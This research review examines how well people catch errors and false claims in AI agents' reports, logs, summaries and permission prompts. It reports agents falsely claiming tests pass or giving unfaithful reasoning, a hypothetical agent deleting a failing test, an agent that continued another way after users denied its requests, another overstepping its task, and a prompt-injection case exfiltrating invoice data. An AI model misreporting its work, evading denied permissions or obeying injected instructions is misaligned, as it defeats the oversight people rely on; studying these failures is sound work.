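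*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system that carries out research, includes the closest test of whether people notice false statements in an agent's own account. The researchers altered a paper about one of the system's projects so that it misrepresented what the code and logs showed, then gave four reviewers one hour with the paper and the code. The reviewers reported 21 suspected errors, but only one matched an error the researchers had inserted. The other 20 may have been false alarms or real flaws in the agent's work. Four other reviewers, who could also question an AI assistant with access to the full research record, found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each.

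These averages are very uncertain because each group had four people. But the result suggests that false reports can be hard to expose even when the evidence exists. A developer can check "All tests pass" with one search, while a reviewer with a research paper has to work out which of its many claims to doubt and then find the relevant code, all within the hour.

The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those that were wrong by four. This is encouraging if the largest errors do the most harm, but in software a tiny error can result in a wrong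 invoice for every customer.

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such notes may be easier to correct because they can be compared with what somebody said. A garbled drug name also tends to look wrong on the page. According to the same paper, omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. This distinction applies to agents' reports, which leave out most of what the agent did.

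### Planted errors and real ones

Most of these catch rates come from experiments with planted errors, and the rates in real work could be higher or lower. The programming experiment may understate how well people catch defects, because missing one had no consequences. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the result had mattered. The participants were also new to the code, whereas developers often know the program an agent has changed.

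Other features of the experiment probably made the defects easier to catch. The agent delivered faulty code in four of the six tasks, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Participants also knew after the first round that some of the code was wrong. Each task involved a single function with all its requirements on one page, while an agent that works for forty minutes may change dozens of files. The participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, which would remind most people to pay attention.

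For these reasons, 39% is not a good estimate of the share of errors that a developer's check would find. The way the checks failed is more likely to carry over to other work, because a test that includes no refund cannot reveal that a program mishandles refunds, however large or small the program is.

Studies of real errors avoid the artificial setting, but in them it is hard to count the errors people missed. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept complete records of three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents at an X-ray facility. They traced each error correction to the people and agents involved, and found that 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. But an error enters such a record only when a person or an agent notices it, so the record cannot show how many errors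 the whole team missed.

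## Does showing people what the agent did help them find errors?

In experiments, better displays of an agent's work have saved people time without clearly helping them find more errors. In principle, a record of the agent's actions should help people choose checks that can reveal its errors. For example, a developer can compare the claim "All tests pass" with the commands in the log. The log may also be the only place that shows a file was deleted, since reports leave out most of what an agent does.

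### Errors on the screen

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser while the agent works. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had used agents before.

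In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

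In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the trace, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

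Everyone had the trace, so these results cannot show how many errors people would have missed without it. The share of wrong results also depends on the agent, and today's agents are more capable. But the study does show that many participants looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the steps only if something seemed wrong. They could easily miss an error that looked normal. One participant noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, but trusted it anyway.

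### What a shorter trace leaves out

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Most of a typical trace is irrelevant to checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) manually reviewed the records of 96 web tasks and found that a reader needed only about three of the twelve steps in an average task to verify the result. The other steps were failed attempts, page loading and abandoned searches.

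An obvious remedy is to summarise. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks, with the full trace still available:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* design explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a mark beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

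Participants judged whether each answer was correct. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right judgement.

| Design | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

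People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For example, looking up the prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the passes is a sensible way to calculate the aquarium savings, even if the agent made up one of the prices. Developers who judge an agent's work by its plan risk missing errors for the same reason.

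The specification drew attention to what the agent had assumed or failed to find. One participant ranked it first for this reason and felt that the other designs made the results seem more certain than they were. However, each design was tested on different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, partly because they found it hard to follow the agent's process from the specification alone. They may have found more errors because the specification left them unsatisfied and they kept looking.

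### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

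| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time per task, all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Share of judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

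If the scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that the average person who found an error with the new interface was faster than about 74% of those who found one with the ordinary trace. The equivalent figures are 57% for accuracy and 80% for confidence after missing an error, where 50% would mean no difference. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the intervals for time and accuracy include it, so those two differences could be due to chance.

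The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

People's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had caught an error. With the ordinary trace, they were about equally confident whether they had rejected a wrong answer (3.54) or accepted one (3.64). With the new interface, they were more confident when they had accepted a wrong answer (4.82) than when they had rejected one (4.23).

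The green ticks beside requirements marked as completed may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's account, and ticked a requirement if the agent said it had met it, even when it had not. In the invoicing example, a list made this way would have a tick beside "run the tests". The developer would then see the same false claim twice, and might take the second as confirmation of the first.

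Participants also tended to check the parts with clear right answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the web, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

### Actions and the agent's account of them

A false tick is possible because a trace can mix log entries, which the agent does not write, with the agent's own narration. The agent can write "I have confirmed that the tests pass" whether or not it ran anything. Narration in the middle of a task is therefore no better evidence than the final report. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve experienced users of coding agents. The users doubted the agents' summaries and preferred a record of observable actions.

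Even a log of an agent's actions may not show whether they worked. In the pizza order, a list of clicks could have shown that the agent pressed "add to cart" three times, but the user would have had to check the cart to see whether the website had accepted all three items.

*Stated reasoning* is the part of the narration in which a model explains why it is doing something. It is *faithful* if it reflects the process that led to the action. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies which found that even highly capable models can give unfaithful explanations. For example, an agent might explain that it chose a product because the product met all the user's conditions, when the agent had failed to apply the right filters.

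*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what agents wrote while using websites with *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Two agents noted that a box agreeing to share the user's information was already ticked, and left it ticked because the task did not require them to touch it. A supervisor who read this could have stepped in. OpenAI's agent Operator did not show its reasons by default, so the researchers asked for them afterwards. They caution that even reasons written before an action may be rationalisations rather than its true cause. Stated reasoning can therefore give a supervisor useful warnings, but it is weak evidence that the agent did its work properly.

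### Flawed reasoning that people accept

People also miss flaws visible in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI model, with a picture and the model's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning so that it skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

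| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing an important step | 39.4% |
| Contradictory | 69.0% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |

Sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.5 for contradictions but only 0.7 for missing steps, using the figure for sound reasoning as the false-alarm rate. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to work out what a missing step should have been. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the reasoning of six models.

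Readers had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error when the reasoning was written in a confident tone, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely", than when the tone was neutral. This estimate includes reasoning that had no errors, so the confident tone may have made readers less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The researchers asked everyone directly about errors, so people who read an agent's reasoning in ordinary use may well notice fewer errors.

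Seeing an AI system's reasoning can also lead people to set aside what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whether to hire job candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's recommendation. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers gave participants a rating of each candidate's personality fit and told them the system didn't have it. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the system in 77.3% of these decisions. Agreement was 81.3% among those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw a longer version.

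The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points among those who saw the brief version and 15.0 among those who saw the longer one. This comparison may overstate the harm, because reasoning had slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when people had no information that the system lacked. Those who saw it therefore had less room to improve. The rise in agreement is stronger evidence, since participants had already made their own decision and knew what the system was missing.

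Source material seems to help people find errors more than explanations do. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who got an AI-written explanation relied more on the system's answers, and were worse at detecting errors, than people who had only the source document. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment with similar results. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer.

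### Supervising an agent as it works

Watching an agent live gives people a chance to stop it before an error does harm. To test this, Tang and colleagues had 22 people complete eight tasks on their own and supervise Operator on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks used a mock website with one dark pattern. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of the agent's screen beside its written plan. They could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or object by skipping the task.

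People generally avoided dark patterns more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. For example, they avoided a harmful default setting in 80% of cases when supervising, compared with 33% when alone. The researchers write that people did better when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four, and a worse result in two.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from human attention. When the researchers had tested Operator alone, it avoided eleven of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't recognised it.

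Supervising the agent seems to have narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but their comments help explain it. Several looked only at the product the agent selected, and two inspected only the tab it opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

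The display also took effort to follow. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the agent's screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website. Adding the agent's reasons to the display might have helped, though the hiring experiment suggests that it could also have made people more inclined to agree with the agent.

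Reading a log afterwards removes the time pressure, but it can still limit people to checking the steps the agent took. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study complained, "We can only validate by the path they go through." If an agent compares three shops and overlooks a cheaper fourth, someone reading the log won't learn about the fourth, even if the log is accurate.

### Connecting each claim to its evidence

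Some newer designs try to avoid both long traces and misleading summaries by linking claims directly to the actions behind them. LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) copies the record of a coding agent's session and has a second AI system arrange it as a network of claims, actions, files and checks. A reviewer can start from the claim "All tests pass" and follow a link to the test run that supports it.

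Such links could also show how much a test result covers. In one example session, the agent wrote a new function and tested it, then added code to handle an unusual case and ran another test. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final message, but the network showed which test had covered which part. This would help when a report cites a genuine test result that applies to an earlier version of the program.

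The links are less reliable than the copied records, because the second AI system decides which records support which claims. It could wrongly link "All tests pass" to a text search over the test files, making an unsupported claim look well supported. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links can be wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and did not test it with users.

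Zhang and colleagues tested their system, HANSEL, with 14 people. HANSEL selects the web pages that an agent relied on and opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong town, the user can see the town highlighted and correct it on the page. Each participant worked on four tasks with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that had links to the agent's sources. Both interfaces showed the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice the error.

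| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time savings and increase in confidence were statistically significant, but the improvement in accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, there were two more correct submissions out of 28 with HANSEL. The study was too small to tell whether this reflects a useful benefit or none.

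HANSEL saved time partly because people did less checking of their own. People using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser. They stayed inside the system throughout 5% of the tasks they got right, compared with half when they used HANSEL. Repeating a search is slow, but it can turn up something the agent overlooked. Some HANSEL users checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted the answer. People using HANSEL also depended on an AI model to choose the pages, and in a separate test the model had missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered.

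Yan and colleagues found a clearer improvement in accuracy with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the ordinary text record. They took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 100 seconds with the text record.

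However, people knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a developer reading a report has to decide what to doubt. Red marks also help only with actions that failed. In the invoicing example, the agent's search of the test files worked, so VibeTrace would not have marked it. The results suggest that a good diagram helps people investigate a known problem, but not that it helps them discover one.

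### Can a log reassure people who never open it?

The mere presence of a log might also make people check less. Someone might assume that an agent with a detailed log must be reliable, or that a colleague will read the log. In Toff and Simon's news experiment, a list of sources was enough to restore most of the lost trust.

None of these experiments with agents tests that possibility. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues all compared different ways of presenting an agent's work, so every participant had some record of it. The hiring experiment comes closer, because one group saw only a message that the AI system was thinking. But the other groups watched the system's reasoning appear word by word and presumably read it, and that reasoning was an argument for a recommendation, not a list of actions.

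One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This hints that displayed evidence may reassure people even when the answer is wrong, but that participant had at least looked at the evidence. To find out whether an unopened log has the same effect, researchers would need to include a group with no log and count the checks that both groups can make, such as running the tests themselves.

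## Do people watch more closely when the agent acts on their behalf?

No experiment seems to have tested this directly, and related research supports two opposite predictions. A developer who will have to answer for wrong invoices has a good reason to open the log. But because the developer has handed the repair to an agent, they may know less about it, feel less responsible for it and check it less.

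Both effects can occur at once, because they change different parts of the rule for when a check is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 6%. If the developer has to deal with the angry customers personally, an error might be twice as bad for them, and the threshold would fall to 3%. But if they also did not follow the work, a check might take twice as long and find half as many errors. The threshold would then rise to 12%, so the developer would have reason to check less than before despite having more to lose.

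### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed their flight simulation with an experiment, published in 2000, on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or specifically for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Other kinds of accountability don't necessarily help. For example, a developer who must justify missing a deadline, rather than releasing the program, has a reason not to look for the test run.

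Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which automated aids could lead them into either kind of error. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, perhaps because they already answer for their flights at work. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

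This link came from an analysis after the experiment, and it is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have been more likely to call themselves accountable afterwards.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough either. In an experiment with an AI-based decision-support dashboard, people who learned that the system made errors verified its data more intensively. People who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not, which surprised the researchers. In the rule, information about errors raises *p*, while responsibility raises *L*. But warnings don't always work, as the first flight simulation showed.

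Accountability may also help more when the machine is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability might therefore make less difference with agents that are right most of the time, because people have fewer errors to catch.

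Employers can hold a developer accountable for the outcome (whether the invoices are right) or for the process (whether the developer opened the log). In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process. But forecasters find out whether their predictions came true, while a developer may never hear about a silent defect. When outcomes are this hard to see, an employer may have to ask about the process.

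### Higher stakes, and the limits of good intentions

People generally say they check more when an error would matter more. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. Another said they checked less when rushing, even if quality suffered.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found the same pattern among people who use agents in software work. They interviewed 18 practitioners, then surveyed 115 others about what they let agents do on their computers and how they monitor them. The table gives answers from the 107 survey respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or were not sure whether they had.

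| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Overseeing the agent more closely when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
| Checking unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Sometimes reducing or skipping review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Having become less careful about permission requests over time | 33.6% |
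| Paying less attention once the agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Being more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

The 42.1% gave time, fatigue or too much information as reasons. One interviewee said that closely following an agent's reasoning made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefited from it. Skipping the reasoning may do little harm if the developer looks at the log or the code instead. In the full sample, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. But one interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything", and only tested the result later.

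Practitioners also limited what they handed over. Of the 107, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. About two-thirds were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. But a developer who refuses an agent access to customer data may still accept its claim about the tests without checking.

Even after firmly refusing a request, a user cannot be sure what the agent will do next. One interviewee denied several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which was within its permissions but went beyond the task.

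Of the full sample, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but did not show the changes. A developer like this would probably catch the false "All tests pass" if they also asked to see the test run.

These answers describe what people believe they do. Salerno and colleagues mention eye-tracking research that found reviewers did not review AI-written code the way they said they would. Salerno and colleagues' own results also suggest some overconfidence. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it in their own words, described partial or no understanding. The participants were volunteers, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

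In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants who were offered AI help chose to verify the system's work in 230 of 392 trials, rejected its help in 114 and delegated fully in only 48. Even in trials where they rated their trust as high, they kept control 79.3% of the time. People evidently don't treat trust as a reason to stop checking altogether.

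### Feeling less like the author

The opposite prediction draws on research into the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one controls an action and, through it, what happens. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. The researchers automated these steps one at a time:

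| Choosing the heading | Entering it | Engaging it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person |
| Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Person |
| Computer | Computer | Computer |

After nine trials at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every step the computer took over.

Participants also estimated the time between the command and the message that reported whether the conflict was over. People usually perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, a distortion known as *intentional binding*, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. The estimates grew as automation increased. At the highest level, participants had no keypress to judge from and used a light and a sound instead, which may have affected their estimates. But the estimates also grew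 across the three levels where participants pressed the same button, so losing earlier choices, such as which heading to take, seems in itself to have weakened their sense of agency.

The participants accurately sensed that they had less control. The experiment did not measure whether they also monitored the aircraft less carefully, and Berberian and colleagues left later research to test whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance.

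Giving orders can weaken the sense of agency too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The review infers that they also felt less responsible. That inference is plausible, but the orders in the experiment were coercive, which makes them rather different from asking an agent to repair a program.

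Automation can also strengthen people's sense of agency when it improves their performance and they keep operating the system themselves, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. A developer who types code with the help of AI suggestions may therefore feel fully like its author, unlike one who gives the AI a task and leaves for a meeting.

How responsible people feel for AI-assisted work may depend more on whether they understand it than on whether they typed it. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people who did not understand such work felt little responsibility for maintaining or defending it. One programmer expected to be annoyed at having to fix code he or she did not understand because "I don't even feel responsible for it". Yet people could feel strong ownership of work they weren't sure they could have done without AI. Only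 42% were sure they could have done their high-ownership task alone, compared with 63% for the task they felt less ownership of.

The same work suggests that finding and rejecting bad AI output can make people feel that the result is theirs. If so, checking may make people feel responsible, as well as result from that feeling. This is another reason not to assume that the pilots who felt accountable checked more because of that feeling.

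In the early interviews for Dissanayake and colleagues' research, one participant worried that "letting something else act on our behalf" could make people take less responsibility for their actions. In the programming experiment, one participant knew what output to expect and accepted the code without understanding all of it, then ran the tests. Another accepted code because doing the work independently would have taken too long. Neither denied being responsible, but they lacked the knowledge or time to do much to act on it, which supports the prediction that people check less because they know less. Less experienced programmers fixed fewer silent defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

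### Vague instructions and convenient ignorance

People sometimes have a reason not to find out how a machine achieved its result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a task in which lying pays. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the real roll. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

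The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it in one of three ways. In another experiment with 801 people, those assigned to the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. The results were very similar in both experiments.

| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
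|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it morally uncomfortable to spell out a lie, and that setting a vague goal lets them avoid that discomfort. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to write "if the die shows one, report six". They can also claim not to have known what the program would do with that setting.

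The 15% figure calls for some caution because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. But the researchers found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. They had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%, which is notable because those participants had to state every lie explicitly.

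It is less certain that participants wanted to remain ignorant. The researchers asked them what moral emotions they felt when delegating, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Participants may have chosen the profit setting knowing what it would do.

The interface seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for AI models. In a similar experiment about taxes, people told AI models to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to (82.9% against 85.0%). The agents differed more in obedience, with the models carrying out most requests for full cheating and human agents only about 25% to 40%. The models are now old, so their obedience is a poor guide to how current agents would behave.

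People usually give agents instructions that are more like a goal than a list of rules. A developer might write "get the tests passing by noon" without saying how. If the agent then deletes a failing test, the developer can meet the deadline without having asked for anything improper, and may prefer not to open the log.

Köbis and colleagues did not test that last step. They measured what people asked for before the program acted, not whether anyone checked what it had done. Participants received no report that might be false and had no log to open. The incentives also differ. Cheating earned participants money, whereas a false report about tests usually hurts the developer. The comparison fits best when a developer gets credit for finishing on time and someone else has to deal with the faulty invoices.

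### The missing comparison

To find out whether people watch their own agent more closely, researchers would need to compare how they watch it with how they watch someone else's agent or a system that only gives advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that delegating a whole task differs from taking advice because the system may plan and carry out actions for the user, but it surveyed people's preferences and trust, not how closely they watched. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared the AI advisers people chose when seeking advice with those they chose for hypothetical tasks, where the adviser would be consulted, write a draft or act for them. It did not measure how people checked the work.

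Tang and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this by comparing people who used websites themselves with people who supervised an agent. But all the supervisors oversaw the same agent in the same role, so the study cannot show whether feeling that the agent was theirs affected how closely they watched.

An experiment could test this with the invoicing repair. Every participant would receive the same code, the same log and the same false message, "All tests pass". One group would set the task and let an agent change the program. A second would set the task but receive the repair as advice and enter it themselves. A third would review a repair by an agent that a colleague had instructed. In each group, half the participants would lose part of their payment if they released a faulty program. For the other half, the colleague would lose the money instead.

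The researchers would record who opened the log, who ran the tests and who rejected the report. They would also include true reports, to tell whether people had become better at spotting false reports or just more suspicious of all reports. If fewer people opened the log when the agent had changed the program than when it had only advised them, letting the agent act would have reduced scrutiny. If people checked their own agent more than a colleague's, but only when they bore the loss themselves, the stakes would explain the difference better than ownership.

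Such an experiment would need many more people than most studies of agents have had. If 50% of people in one group would open the log and 65% in the other would, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to give everyone the same written requirements and time to study them. Otherwise the people who had set the task would know it better, and the researchers could mistake that knowledge for closer attention.

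## Does asking people to approve each action work?

Asking for approval stops some harmful actions, but participants in a test with more than a thousand people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Smaller experiments have found much higher catch rates when harmful requests were common and reviewing them was people's only task. A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, so unlike a report or a log, it gives the user a chance to prevent the harm.

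### From command to consequence

When an agent chooses an action that its settings don't already allow, the software running it pauses and asks the user to approve the action. The user can approve or refuse, and can often turn off further requests of the same kind. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

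Before approving an action, the user has to work out what it would do, often with little help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine setup step but runs whatever code the file contains.

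Sometimes the danger comes from an earlier step rather than from the action the user is asked to approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

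Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should include by having 80 unpaid volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four designs. One, the consequence summary, contained the same facts as the full log but stated the combined effect of the agent's actions in one place.

| Prompt design | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
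|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

More information made people refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but it also seems to have helped them tell the two apart. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence summary. It is uncertain whether the summary works better than the log, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference in harmful approvals (7.9 percentage points) included zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log.

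Even an ideal approval prompt would not expose the false report in the invoicing example, because Claude Code lets an agent search files without asking, and the agent never asked to run the tests.

### Why people stop reading

*Approval fatigue* means that people attend less closely to permission prompts as the prompts accumulate, partly because careful reading takes time. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewing a hundred requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. Most of that time would be spent on harmless requests. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

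In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked at only part of a request, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A tool that learned from these approvals could start allowing actions that people don't want.

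Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything. Turning off prompts can be reasonable if the agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but these figures do not measure how many users had one.

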